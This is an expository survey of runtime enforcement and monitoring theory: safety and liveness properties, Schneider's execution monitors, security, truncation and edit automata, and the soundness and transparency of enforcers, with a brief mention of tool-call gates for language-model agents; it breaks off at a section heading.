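# Enforceable and monitorable properties: what a runtime mechanism can prevent and what it can only detect

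## Actions, traces and the properties they satisfy

Runtime enforcement is a family of techniques for keeping a running system within stated rules. A mechanism sits between the system and its environment, receives each step the system attempts, and stops or changes the steps that would break a rule. Firewalls, operating-system access checks and the guardrails on language-model agents are all forms of enforcement. Runtime monitoring watches the same steps but only reports violations. The usual alternative is to prove a program correct before it runs. That gets harder very quickly as programs grow, because the number of states a checker has to explore explodes. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) presents runtime methods as a compromise for that reason.

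In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies can be enforced by a mechanism that can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program before a violation. Later researchers asked the same question about mechanisms with more or fewer powers. The answers depend on the logical form of the policy, so the theory starts by defining a run and what it means for a run to obey a policy.

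### Actions and traces

An action is a single system step that the mechanism can observe. The modeller chooses how fine the steps are. Schneider allows anything from single memory accesses to whole method calls, and a model can also treat the passing of time as an action. The examples need only six actions: `read` (the system reads a file), `send` (it sends a message out), `request`, `answer`, `routine` (a harmless step) and `tick` (one unit of time passes).

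A trace is a sequence of actions that records one run. The trace `read routine send` is finite, and the trace `request answer request answer …` is infinite. If $\Sigma$ is the set of actions, $\Sigma^*$ is the set of finite traces, $\Sigma^\omega$ is the set of infinite traces, and $\Sigma^\infty$ is the set of both. Infinite traces are useful, even though nobody ever observes one, because a server or an operating system has no planned last step and because properties that use words like "eventually" have to be defined over runs with no fixed end.

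A prefix is the part of a trace up to some point. The prefixes of `read routine send` are the empty trace, `read`, `read routine` and the trace itself. At any moment of a run, a runtime mechanism can base its decisions only on the prefix produced so far.

The same finite trace can be either a finished run or the visible beginning of a longer one. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that only the second reading makes sense for monitoring, because the system continues after observation stops. Enforcement cannot ignore finished runs as easily, since an enforcer may itself end the run. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, therefore give every requirement two parts, one for finite traces and one for infinite traces.

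### Properties and four example policies

A property is a requirement that each trace satisfies or violates on its own, without comparison with other traces. Mathematically it is just a set $P \subseteq \Sigma^\infty$, the set of traces that satisfy it, and a system satisfies the property when every trace it can produce lies in $P$. Four properties serve as running examples:

- Policy A: no `send` after a `read`.
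- Policy B: every `request` eventually gets an `answer`.
- Policy C: every `request` gets an `answer` within three ticks.
- Policy D: from some point on, only `routine` actions occur.

Policy A is Schneider's example, a crude guard against downloaded code that reads private files and mails them out. It allows any number of sends before the first read and none afterwards.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) calls policy B guaranteed service. By convention, an `answer` settles every request open at that moment. A finite trace satisfies B if no request is open when the trace ends, so `request answer` satisfies B and `request` alone does not.

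Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), use policy C with deliveries in place of answers. A trace violates C at the fourth tick after a request that is still open. The trace `request tick tick tick` therefore satisfies C, although the request is open, and one more `tick` violates it. Basin and colleagues also assume that every infinite trace contains infinitely many ticks. Otherwise a run in which the clock never advances, such as one `request` followed by `routine` for ever, would satisfy C. Only policy C refers to time, so the traces for A, B and D omit ticks.

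An infinite trace satisfies policy D when it contains only finitely many actions other than `routine`. The system must eventually perform only `routine` actions, but it has no deadline for doing so. A finite trace satisfies D if it is empty or ends in `routine`. This matches Falcone and colleagues' description of such requirements, in which a satisfying infinite trace has only good prefixes from some point on.

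### Policies that compare several runs

Some important requirements are not properties. The standard example is information flow, the rule that secrets must not influence what outsiders can observe. Its best-known formal version is noninterference, which *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) traces to work by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. Noninterference requires that whatever an agent with access to secrets does, an observer without that access sees exactly what it would have seen if the agent had done nothing. It is not a property because it compares one run with another.

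An example from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows why no test on single runs can determine whether a program leaks a secret. A program holds a secret bit and outputs one bit, which it picks freely from 0, 1 and the secret. Its possible outputs are therefore the same whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret, so it leaks the secret completely. Yet each of its runs (secret 0 with output 0, secret 1 with output 1) is also a possible run of the harmless program. Any property of single runs that accepts all the runs of the harmless program must therefore accept all the runs of the leaky one.

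The argument works because if every trace in a set lies in $P$, so does every trace in any subset. Removing runs can, however, violate an information-flow requirement. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of traces hyperproperties, and not all of them concern secrets. For example, "the mean response time in each run is under one second" is a property, but the same limit on the mean over all runs is not. A slow run may be acceptable under the second requirement if enough other runs are fast.

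A mechanism that follows one run, and knows nothing else about the system, cannot enforce such a rule exactly, but it can enforce a stricter property. Schneider observes that execution monitors advertised as preventing information flow do this, and policy A is an example. The stricter property also forbids some harmless behaviour. A program that reads a file and then sends an unrelated greeting violates policy A, even though it leaks nothing.

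### Safety and liveness

Among properties, the most useful division concerns when a violation becomes final. A safety property is one whose every violation happens at a definite point, after which no continuation can repair it. Informally, it states that some bad thing never happens. In symbols, with $\sigma_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ actions of $\sigma$ (or all of $\sigma$, if it is shorter), $P$ is a safety property when every trace $\sigma \in \Sigma^\infty$ meets the condition

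$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \tau \in \Sigma^\infty : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P .$$

A liveness property is one that every finite trace can still be extended to satisfy. Informally, some good thing happens in the end, and it is never too late for it:

$$\forall \alpha \in \Sigma^* \;\; \exists \beta \in \Sigma^\infty : \; \alpha\beta \in P .$$

Alpern and Schneider gave these definitions for infinite traces only, treating a finished run as one that repeats its last state forever. Basin and colleagues spell out how safety extends to finite traces, and under this extension some properties stop being safety properties. For example, "the run begins with a request" is a safety property on infinite traces, because no continuation can correct a wrong first action. It is not one if finite traces are included and the empty trace counts as a violation, because adding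 a `request` to the empty trace gives a trace that satisfies the property. Under the definition above, every prefix of a trace that satisfies a safety property must satisfy it too.

Policy A is a safety property because every violating trace has a first `send` that follows a `read`, and nothing that happens later undoes it. Policy C is also a safety property. Here the bad thing is the fourth tick to pass while a request is open.

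Policy B is a liveness property, since appending an `answer` to any finite trace leaves no request open. It is not a safety property, because the infinite trace `request routine routine …` violates it even though an `answer` could still have followed any finite prefix. Policy D is also a liveness property, since continuing any finite trace with `routine` forever satisfies it. It is not a safety property either, because a trace that alternates `send` and `routine` forever violates it even though any finite prefix could still have been continued with only `routine`.

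Policies B and C look like two versions of one requirement, but the deadline moves it from one class to the other. Schneider observes the same about the availability of computing resources. "Nobody is denied the resource for ever" is not a safety property, but it becomes one if the rule sets a maximum waiting time. The deadline also makes the requirement stricter. Assuming time never stops, every infinite trace that satisfies C also satisfies B, but a system that always takes five ticks to answer satisfies B and violates C.

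Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. One example is "only `routine` actions occur until an answer comes, and an answer does come". A `send` before the first answer violates it, and no later action can repair the violation, so it is not a liveness property. An endless run of `routine` steps also violates it, but no single step makes the violation final, so it is not a safety property. The requirement is the conjunction of a safety property (only `routine` actions occur before the first answer) and a liveness property (an answer comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a conjunction of this kind.

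Their proof uses topology, but the idea needs only a few definitions. For any property $P$, a finite trace is *doomed* if no continuation of it, including the empty one, satisfies $P$. Let $S$ be the set of traces with no doomed prefix, and let $L$ be the set of traces that either satisfy $P$ or have a doomed prefix.

- $S$ is a safety property. A trace outside $S$ has a doomed prefix, and every continuation of that prefix has it too.
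- $L$ is a liveness property. If a finite trace is doomed, all its continuations are in $L$. If it is not, some continuation satisfies $P$ and is in $L$ for that reason.
- $P$ is exactly the overlap of $S$ and $L$. A trace that satisfies $P$ has no doomed prefix, so it lies in both sets. A trace in both has no doomed prefix and must therefore satisfy $P$.

In 2026, Amjad and colleagues proved the theorem again by a related method, using prefixes that already determine the outcome, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

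The informative half is $S$, the smallest safety property that contains $P$. It excludes exactly those traces that violate $P$ at an identifiable moment. The liveness half is less informative, because Alpern and Schneider also show that if there are at least two states, every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties. These can be obtained by weakening $P$ in two incompatible ways, for instance to "$P$ holds, or the run ends in endless reads" and "$P$ holds, or the run ends in endless sends". The only property that is both safety and liveness is the trivial one that every trace satisfies.

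### Monitors and enforcers

A monitor reads a trace and issues verdicts but changes nothing. Falcone and colleagues describe it as a map from a sequence of actions to a sequence of verdicts. Monitors commonly use three verdicts, which Amjad and colleagues define in terms of the infinite continuations of the prefix seen so far. The verdict is "true" if all these continuations satisfy the property, "false" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. Monitorability concerns which properties let a monitor reach a final verdict.

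An enforcer receives the actions a system attempts and decides which take effect, so it maps the attempted trace to the trace that takes effect. The output trace should satisfy the property, and an attempted trace that already satisfies it should be left unchanged. Older papers often use "monitor" for both enforcers and mechanisms that only detect violations. Schneider's "execution monitoring", for example, is enforcement because it terminates programs.

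Suppose a system under policy A attempts `routine read send routine`. A monitor and two simple enforcers treat it as follows.

| Attempted action | Monitor's verdict | Enforcer that can only halt the system | Enforcer that can drop single actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `routine` | undecided | lets it pass | lets it pass |
| `read` | undecided | lets it pass | lets it pass |
| `send` | false | stops the system | drops it |
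| `routine` | false | (no longer attempted) | lets it pass |

The monitor alone reports the message but does not stop it. The halting enforcer produces the trace `routine read`, and the other enforcer produces `routine read routine`. Both traces satisfy policy A, but the second preserves more of the system's other work.

Cassar also distinguishes runtime adaptation, in which the mechanism may let the violation happen and then takes remedial steps, such as reconfiguring the system so that the error does not recur. These steps can limit the harm, but the violating action stays in the trace.

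This difference in timing demands more of an enforcer. In the set-up of Basin and colleagues, the enforcer intercepts an action before the system executes it and checks whether the trace so far, with that action added, still complies. It must decide without knowing what the system will attempt next, and it cannot revise its output afterwards. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) states this as a monotonicity condition: when the input grows by one event, the new output must be a continuation of the old one. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes the same distinction for language-model agents that call software tools, separating the actions an agent proposes from the trace that the mechanism commits. An email that the mechanism blocks appears only among the proposals, while one that it lets through stays in the committed trace whatever the agent proposes next.

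## What an enforcer that can only halt can guarantee

The simplest enforcer can intervene only by ending the run. Schneider called the class of such mechanisms EM, for execution monitoring, and called the system they watch the target. Security kernels and most hardware protection belong to EM. Compilers and theorem provers do not, because they work from the program's text and can analyze all its possible runs. Schneider also excludes tools that rewrite a program before it starts. A mechanism in EM observes only the steps of the current run. The question is which policies it can enforce exactly, stopping every run that violates the policy and no others.

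### From three premises to safety

Schneider's argument starts from the fact that the mechanism observes only one run. It applies a test to that run and terminates the target if the test fails. Any policy it enforces must therefore accept a system exactly when each of the system's runs passes the test, which makes the policy a property $P$. Noninterference is not a property because it compares runs with one another.

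The mechanism also cannot see the future. Suppose that a finite trace $\alpha$ violates the policy but a longer trace $\alpha\beta$ satisfies it. The mechanism could let $\alpha$ happen in the hope that $\beta$ will follow, but the target might stop right after $\alpha$, and the violation would stand. So the mechanism has to prevent $\alpha$, and by doing so it also prevents the acceptable trace $\alpha\beta$. Exact enforcement is possible only if later actions never repair a violation. For every finite trace $\alpha$:

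$$\alpha \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \forall \tau \in \Sigma^\infty : \; \alpha\tau \notin P .$$

This condition is prefix closure, which means that every prefix of an acceptable trace is also acceptable. Policy B (every `request` eventually gets an `answer`) fails it, because `request answer` is acceptable but its prefix `request` is not.

The last premise is that termination happens at some moment, after finitely many steps. If a run is unacceptable, some finite part of it must already be unacceptable:

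$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i : \; \sigma_{\le i} \notin P .$$

Finite rejection requires every infinite trace that violates a property to have a finite prefix that also violates it. The requirement "every run ends" satisfies prefix closure, because no finite trace violates it, but it fails finite rejection, because an infinite trace violates it even though none of its finite prefixes do. An enforcer would have to cut off an endless run at some point, and whatever the cutoff point, it would also cut off runs that go on a little longer and then end by themselves.

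A property is a safety property exactly when it satisfies both prefix closure and finite rejection. If $P$ satisfies both and $\sigma$ violates $P$, then some prefix of $\sigma$ violates $P$ by finite rejection, and every continuation of that prefix violates $P$ by prefix closure. Conversely, if $P$ is a safety property and $\sigma$ violates it, some prefix of $\sigma$ has no acceptable continuation. Since this includes the empty continuation, the prefix itself violates $P$, which gives finite rejection. Every extension of $\sigma$ also continues that prefix and so violates $P$, which gives prefix closure.

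Schneider's theorem therefore shows that no mechanism in EM can exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property. As with information flow, a mechanism can still enforce a stricter safety property, but this also forbids some acceptable behaviour. At the extreme, the stricter property forbids every run, which prevents all violations but makes the system useless.

### Security automata

Schneider uses a security automaton to turn a safety property into a working mechanism. The automaton has a finite or countably infinite set of states, some of them initial, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and action. It reads a trace one action at a time and tracks the states it could be in. It rejects the trace if an action leaves it with no possible state, and otherwise accepts it, whether the trace is finite or infinite.

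The automaton for Policy A (no `send` after a `read`) needs two states, "nothing read" and "something read". In "nothing read", every action is allowed, and `read` leads to "something read". In "something read", every action except `send` has a transition, which leads back to the same state. The enforcer runs the automaton alongside the target and checks each step before it takes effect. If the target attempts `send read routine send`, the enforcer allows the first three actions and halts the target before the second `send`.

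| Attempted action | Current state | Next state | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send` | nothing read | nothing read | lets it pass |
| `read` | nothing read | something read | lets it pass |
| `routine` | something read | something read | lets it pass |
| `send` | something read | none | terminates the target |

The trace that takes effect is `send read routine`. The first message goes out because nothing had been read when the target sent it.

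States can also have internal structure. In Schneider's automaton for access control, each state consists of three sets: the principals (users, or programs acting for them), the objects, and the rights that principals hold over objects. One rule lets a principal perform an operation only if it holds the necessary right. Other rules control who may grant or remove rights and who may create or delete principals and objects. Because earlier steps can change the rights, the same operation may be allowed at one point in a run and forbidden at another.

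### Why halting cannot guarantee an answer

In another of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, a service provider may do nothing after a customer pays except serve that customer. A security automaton can enforce this rule, but the rule does not guarantee service, since a provider that takes the money and then stops has not violated it. The stronger requirement, that payment always leads to service, has the same form as policy B and is not a safety property.

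The problem starts when the system attempts a `request`. If the enforcer halts the system then, it prevents the acceptable run `request answer`. If it lets the request pass and the system does nothing more, the trace is `request`, which violates policy B. Halting later does not help, because the request can then never be answered. Policy D (only `routine` actions from some point on) raises the same problem at the first `send`, which is a violation by itself but becomes acceptable once a `routine` follows.

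The boundary also holds in newer settings. Ray considers a gate that blocks individual tool calls by a language-model agent but leaves the agent running. If the gate's tests on each action are reliable, it can enforce exactly the nonempty safety policies whose acceptable prefixes its automaton can recognise. It cannot enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", because a payment it allows may never be confirmed, and blocking the payment would prevent the acceptable run `pay confirm`.

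### Several enforcers at once

Several halting enforcers can monitor the same target without interfering with one another. A step takes effect only if all of them allow it, so together they enforce the conjunction of their policies. The conjunction is also a safety property, because a trace that violates it violates at least one of the policies, and once that violation cannot be undone, the conjunction cannot be satisfied either.

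The combination is safe because the policies are prefix-closed. When one enforcer halts the target, the shortened trace still satisfies the other policies because the run had satisfied them up to that point. This would not be guaranteed if an enforcer could add actions, since an action added to satisfy one policy might violate another.

Schneider therefore recommends writing the policy for a real system as a collection of small automata. They are easier to understand than one large automaton, and different mechanisms can enforce them. In a distributed system, each host can then run just the automata that concern its own actions. Enforcing a host's policy this way requires trusting only that host, and the hosts exchange fewer messages.

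### Safety properties that no mechanism enforces

Every policy that a mechanism in EM can enforce is a safety property, but not every safety property can be enforced this way. An automaton can enforce a policy in practice only under certain assumptions, which Schneider lists.

One is control over the target, meaning that no further actions may occur after the mechanism terminates it. Policy C (an `answer` within three ticks) is a safety property, but halting the system doesn't stop the fourth `tick` from arriving. Halting also can't enforce Schneider's maximum waiting time for a resource if the rule counts seconds. If the rule counts execution steps, halting prevents the violation because a halted system takes no more steps. Basin and colleagues later added the distinction between controllable and merely observable actions to the theory.

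Another assumption is complete mediation, which means that every relevant step of the target reaches the mechanism. For policy A, the automaton's definition of `send` must cover every way the program can send a message, including any deep in its code. If the definition misses one, private files can leave the machine even though the automaton works as designed.

The mechanism must also be isolated from the target. If the target can overwrite the variable that holds the automaton's state, it can read a file, reset the variable to "nothing read" and send the file's contents.

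Mediation can add a lot of overhead. An automaton that reacts to every change in the machine's state has to run at each instruction, because each instruction changes the program counter. Access control on files adds much less, since every file operation already passes control to the operating system through a system call. Schneider also suggests withholding from the automaton any step that would leave its state unchanged. Memory-protection hardware can do this filtering by interrupting the target only for memory references that could change the automaton's state. The filter also needs protection, since a target that corrupts it can hide steps from the automaton.

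Even a mechanism with perfect control, mediation and isolation may be unable to compute the test that a policy requires. Suppose that messages can contain programs and a policy forbids sending any program that would run forever. This is a safety property, because each forbidden message is a definite violation. To enforce it, however, the mechanism would have to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider distinguish this failure from a failure of observation. A mechanism with more computing power might succeed where a weaker one fails, but changing the mechanism does not help if the necessary events are invisible.

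Viswanathan had narrowed Schneider's class with a computability requirement, leaving the co-recursively enumerable properties, those whose violations an algorithm can eventually detect. Hamlen and colleagues found that even the narrowed class contains policies that no execution monitor can enforce. The narrowed class is therefore an upper bound on what execution monitors can enforce, though earlier work had treated it as an exact description.

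### The exact result for truncation automata

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, model an enforcer that can only halt as a truncation automaton. For each state and attempted action, its transition function returns either a new state, in which case the action takes effect, or an instruction to halt. The function must be deterministic, computable and defined for every state and action.

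They give names to the two demands on an enforcer: it is sound if its output always satisfies the property, and transparent if it preserves every attempted trace that already does. If "preserves" means "leaves exactly as it is", a truncation automaton can enforce a property $P$ if and only if three conditions hold:

- $P$ is a safety property.
- The empty trace satisfies $P$.
- An algorithm can decide, for each finite trace, whether it satisfies $P$.

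An enforcer that remembers the whole trace so far shows that these conditions suffice. When the trace is $\alpha$ and the system attempts an action $a$, the enforcer tests whether $\alpha a$ satisfies $P$. It lets $a$ pass if so and halts the system if not. Every finite output satisfies $P$ because it is either empty or has passed the test. An infinite output satisfies $P$ because all its prefixes do and $P$ is a safety property. An attempted trace that satisfies $P$ goes through unchanged because each of its prefixes passes the test.

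The conditions are also necessary. Suppose that some truncation automaton enforces $P$.

- If the system attempts nothing, the output is the empty trace, so soundness requires the empty trace to satisfy $P$.
- If the system attempts a trace $\sigma$ that violates $P$, the enforcer must halt at some action, say the $i$-th. It has no other information, so it halts at the same action on every continuation of $\sigma_{\le i}$. By transparency, none of these continuations can satisfy $P$. The violation is therefore final after $i$ actions, and $P$ is a safety property.
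- To decide whether a finite trace satisfies $P$, run the enforcer on it. The trace satisfies $P$ exactly when it comes out whole.

The condition on the empty trace excludes only one safety property, the one that no trace satisfies. Every trace extends the empty trace, so if the empty trace violates a safety property, every trace does. Ligatti and colleagues point out that no sound enforcer of any kind could enforce this property, because no output would be acceptable.

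Other properties that reject the empty trace, such as "a `request` occurs at some point", are not safety properties. A halting enforcer cannot enforce them because it can only limit what a system does. If the system does nothing, the enforcer cannot produce a `request` itself. A system that never acts therefore satisfies every property that a truncation automaton can enforce.

### What limited memory costs

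The enforcer in the proof stores the entire trace, which grows without limit. Some safety properties do require unbounded storage. Schneider's example requires a variable to equal the sum of its earlier values at every step, so the enforcer has to keep a running total of unbounded size. Schneider expected practical policies to need only modest storage, as those in use at the time did.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) examines what an enforcer can do if it may remember only certain information about the past. A shallow-history automaton stores the set of actions that have taken effect, but not their order or how many times each occurred. This is enough to enforce policy A, since the enforcer only has to know whether `read` is in the set.

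Remembering which events have occurred, but not their order, is not enough to enforce a policy such as "no `send` while a request is open". A `send` is acceptable after `request answer` but not after `answer request`. The enforcer remembers the same set of events in both cases, so it must treat the next `send` the same way. Fong's proof that shallow history cannot enforce some safety properties also relies on different sequences that leave the same memory. Its policy accepts only the sequences $abcd$ and $badc$ and their prefixes. The memory is identical after $ab$ and after $ba$, so an enforcer that allows both full sequences also allows $abdc$, which the policy forbids.

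Several established security policies nevertheless need only the set of earlier accesses, not their order. The best known is the Chinese Wall policy, which keeps a consultant from advising a client while holding inside knowledge of a competitor. Each file belongs to a company, and each company belongs to a conflict-of-interest class, such as banks or oil firms. A consultant may open a file if they have already opened one from the same company, or if they have opened none from any company in the same class. After opening one bank's file, the consultant may open other files from that bank or a file from an oil firm, but not a file from a second bank.

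Fong gives similar constructions for other policies. Under one-out-of-*k* authorization, the enforcer classifies a program by what it does, for instance as a browser, an editor or a command shell, and limits it to the rights of that class. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and can no longer read the user's files. The low-water-mark policy lowers a program's trust level whenever it reads less trustworthy data, and forbids it to write to anything above its current level. The lowest level read so far determines the current level, so the enforcer again needs to remember only the set of past reads.

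Stack inspection, a protection mechanism in Java, and an enforcer that records only the set of past actions can each enforce a policy that the other cannot, so the kind of information matters as well as the amount. Stack inspection bases its decisions on the calls currently in progress, so it can enforce "no call to `b` while `a` is running". A set of past actions is insufficient for this policy because it does not show whether `a` has started again since it last returned. However, stack inspection cannot enforce "no call to `b` once `a` has occurred", which has the form of policy A. When the procedure that read the file returns, its entry leaves the stack, and no trace of the reading remains.

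Fong orders such schemes by how finely they distinguish histories. A scheme that draws strictly more distinctions enforces strictly more policies. The enforcer that records the full history is at the top of the order, and the enforcer with a single state, which records nothing, is at the bottom. The single-state enforcer cannot even enforce policy A, because it has to allow a `send` at the start of a run and so must also allow one after a `read`.

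These comparisons depend on the choice of actions. If each action is labeled with its position in the trace, the set of past actions reveals their order, and a shallow-history automaton can enforce everything that a full-history one can. Fong's restriction also does not put a fixed limit on storage in general. If there are finitely many possible actions, the set of past actions has a maximum size, but if every file counts as a different action, the set can keep growing.

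### Warning the target instead of stopping it

Terminating the target over a single forbidden step is harsh, and the mechanism could instead refuse the step, notify the target and let it try something else. According to Schneider, a mechanism that may choose between notifying and terminating enforces the same class of policies as one that can only terminate. A mechanism that has to notify and let the run continue enforces fewer policies, because some acceptable traces have no acceptable next step.

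A waiting limit that counts execution steps can produce such a trace. Suppose two users are waiting for a resource, the system can serve only one per step, and both reach their limit at the next step. Whatever step the system takes next, at least one user waits too long. Only stopping the system keeps the trace acceptable, although neither user then gets the resource.

Schneider's reply addresses which policies a mechanism can guarantee, but it doesn't answer the practical side of the objection, since a target that survives a refused step can continue its other work. Ray's result supports the reply on the theoretical side, because a gate that refuses single actions can still enforce only safety properties, even if it can also replace one action with another. The edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues can enforce properties beyond safety by suppressing actions and inserting them later.

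## Soundness, transparency and predictability of enforcement

An enforcer that can only halt a run controls only when it stops. One that can also suppress actions and insert its own can turn the same attempted run into many different outputs, so a definition of correct enforcement must specify which outputs are acceptable. Most of the literature bases that definition on soundness and transparency, the two principles that Ligatti and colleagues use to compare different kinds of enforcement mechanisms.

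### The three clauses of effective enforcement

An enforcer effectively enforces a property $P$, in the terminology of Ligatti and colleagues, if for every trace $\sigma$ that the system may attempt there is an output trace $\tau$ such that:

1. Started in its initial state, the enforcer processes all of $\sigma$ and outputs $\tau$.
2. $\tau \in P$.
3. $\sigma \in P \Rightarrow \tau \cong \sigma$.

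The second clause is soundness and the third is transparency. Here $\cong$ is an equivalence relation on traces, chosen in advance, and equality is the strictest choice.

Soundness and transparency are each easy to achieve alone. An enforcer that suppresses every action is sound for policy A (no `send` after a `read`), because the empty trace contains no `send`. It is not transparent under equality, because it turns the valid trace `routine` into the empty trace. An enforcer that lets every action pass is transparent for any property, but it is not sound for policy A because it allows `read send`.

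*Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the defect is less obvious. A server receives requests, sends one reply to each and then writes a log entry. The rule forbids a second request before the reply and a second reply before the log entry. The enforcer suppresses all the server's outputs and blocks all its inputs except those on the port used for logging and shutdown commands. No server can break the rule under this enforcer, so the enforcer is sound. But a server that already obeys the rule waits forever for its first request.

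### Equality or equivalence

Strict equality can be too demanding. In the running example of Ligatti and colleagues, customers at a market take $n$ apples, written `take(n)`, and pay for them, written `pay(n)`. The policy allows either order and treats both as the same transaction. The example's enforcer holds back the first half of a transaction until the second half arrives, then emits both, always with `take` first. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, list its outputs for several inputs, and `pay(1) take(1)` comes out as `take(1) pay(1)`. The enforcer has altered a valid run, so it is not transparent under equality, but the input and output are equivalent if the order within a transaction is ignored.

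Ligatti and colleagues attach one condition to the choice of equivalence, which is that the property must not distinguish between equivalent traces:

$$\sigma \cong \tau \;\Rightarrow\; (\sigma \in P \Leftrightarrow \tau \in P).$$

Equality always meets this condition, but even equality constrains only the finished output, not its timing. Precise enforcement also requires each action of a valid run to take effect at the step where the system attempts it. The market enforcer fails this requirement too, because it holds actions back.

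The condition on $\cong$ is weak enough to make enforcement trivial. Call a property reasonable if the empty trace satisfies it and an algorithm can decide which finite traces satisfy it. Then every reasonable property is effectively enforceable under some equivalence that meets the condition.

The proof uses the coarsest relation allowed. Let $\sigma \cong \tau$ hold exactly when both traces satisfy $P$ or both violate it. This is an equivalence relation, and $P$ does not distinguish between equivalent traces. An enforcer that suppresses everything always outputs the empty trace, which satisfies $P$, so the enforcer is sound. It is also transparent, because any $\sigma$ that satisfies $P$ is equivalent to the empty trace.

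Under this relation, even an enforcer that halts the system at its first action enforces policy B (every `request` eventually gets an `answer`) and policy D (only `routine` actions from some point on), neither of which is a safety property. The result that halting enforces only safety properties therefore depends on interpreting transparency as equality or something close to it. The proof doesn't use the decidability condition, so it also covers the ban on sending programs that run forever, which no algorithm can check.

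A claim that a mechanism enforces a property is incomplete without a definition of which executions count as equivalent. That definition should be based on the differences the system's users can detect or care about, and it should be chosen before asking what is enforceable. Market customers presumably don't mind whether the record lists the apples or the payment first, but they would object if an enforcer sold them nothing and counted this as equivalent to the purchase they attempted.

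### What both demands leave open

Transparency applies only to runs that satisfy the property. If a run violates the property, the definition requires only that the output be valid. The output does not have to relate in any particular way to what the system attempted.

In a simplified market, a valid trace consists of complete transactions, each a `take(n)` followed directly by `pay(n)`. A customer attempts five transactions and pays the wrong amount in the third. One enforcer outputs the longest valid prefix of the attempted run. Another drops the faulty transaction and continues. Both hold back each `take` until the next action arrives, a technique of edit automata.

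| Attempted transaction | Enforcer that keeps the longest valid prefix | Enforcer that drops faulty transactions |
|---|---|---|
| `take(1) pay(1)` | lets it pass | lets it pass |
| `take(2) pay(2)` | lets it pass | lets it pass |
| `take(3) pay(1)` | suppresses it | suppresses it |
| `take(1) pay(1)` | suppresses it | lets it pass |
| `take(4) pay(4)` | suppresses it | lets it pass |

Both enforcers are sound, because each output consists of complete transactions. Both are also transparent, even under equality, because the longest valid prefix of a run without faults is the whole run, and there is nothing to drop. Yet the customer gets two purchases under one enforcer and four under the other.

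The two outputs agree on the first two transactions because transparency requires it. If the customer stopped after the second transaction, the run would be valid, so the output at that point must equal the input. Once the wrong payment arrives, no continuation can make the attempted run valid, so transparency no longer applies and the enforcer may add anything that keeps the output valid. It could replace the faulty transaction with `take(100) pay(100)`, a purchase the customer did not request, and still be sound and transparent.

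The difference matters most where many people share one system. Suppose a hospital uses an enforcer to control drug dispensing, and a doctor forgets to enter the research protocol number that a certain drug requires. If the violation is final, an enforcer that keeps the longest valid prefix will refuse every later request, from every doctor and for every drug. An enforcer that drops only the incomplete request will still allow other valid requests. The definition of effective enforcement does not rank either enforcer above the other.

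### A published automaton that its theorem does not describe

Bielova and Massacci found this gap by accident. As an exercise, they tried to prove that the market automaton enforces the market policy, using the theorem on edit automata from the same paper by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, but the proof failed. The theorem comes with a method for building an enforcer from any property, and they found that this method produces a different automaton from the one in the example.

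The recipe produces an enforcer that records every action the system has attempted and which of them it has held back. When a new action arrives, the enforcer tests whether the whole attempted run, including that action, is valid. If so, it releases all the held actions in order, followed by the new one. Otherwise, it holds the new action too. After a violation that no continuation can repair, the test always fails, so the enforcer releases nothing more. Its output is therefore always the longest valid prefix of the attempted run.

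The market automaton instead issues a warning when a customer takes apples and does not pay at once. Bielova and Massacci compared both machines with the output they expected from the English description of the policy. In this fuller version of the market, customers may pay first and can also `browse`.

| Attempted run | Market automaton | Enforcer built by the recipe | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
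| `pay(1) take(1)` | `take(1) pay(1)` | `pay(1) take(1)` | `pay(1) take(1)` |
| `take(1) browse pay(2) take(2)` | `warn take(2) pay(2)` | nothing | `warn browse pay(2) take(2)` |
| `take(1) pay(2) take(2)` | `warn` | nothing | `pay(2) take(2)` |

The machines produce the same output on the valid run, apart from the order of actions within the transaction, but on the bad runs their outputs differ from each other and from the expected output. The second machine cannot produce the warning because it only releases actions that the system attempted, and no customer attempts a `warn`.

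None of this refutes the theorem, which states that the output is valid and that valid runs are preserved. The expected outputs also depend on Bielova and Massacci's own reading of an English text, because the original paper never defines the market policy formally. They marked three of their fifteen test sequences as unclear. For example, it is unclear what should happen to a first payment if the customer then makes a second payment for a different number of apples. But this ambiguity is also a problem for the original claim, since nobody can prove that an automaton enforces a policy whose valid traces are not fixed.

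To describe the gap, Bielova and Massacci classified edit automata by their possible outputs. A *late automaton* always outputs a prefix of its input, so it can delay or withhold actions but never repairs a run. An *all-or-nothing automaton* is a late automaton that at each step either releases everything it holds or suppresses the current action. The recipe produces a still narrower kind, which also releases everything as soon as the attempted run is valid and never outputs an invalid prefix. Bielova and Massacci found that later work by Talhi and colleagues on enforcers with bounded memory covers only this narrow kind. An engineer who writes an edit automaton by hand will probably want it to do more, and the theorems about the narrow kind then do not guarantee how it behaves on bad runs.

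Cassar makes the related complaint that most approaches do not separate the specification from the enforcer. Whoever writes an edit automaton has to decide both which property should hold and where to suppress or insert actions to make it hold. Cassar would rather have people state the property as a logical formula and let an algorithm build the enforcer. This prevents the mismatch in the market example, but the algorithm's designer then has to choose how to correct violations, once for all properties.

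### Similar inputs, similar outputs

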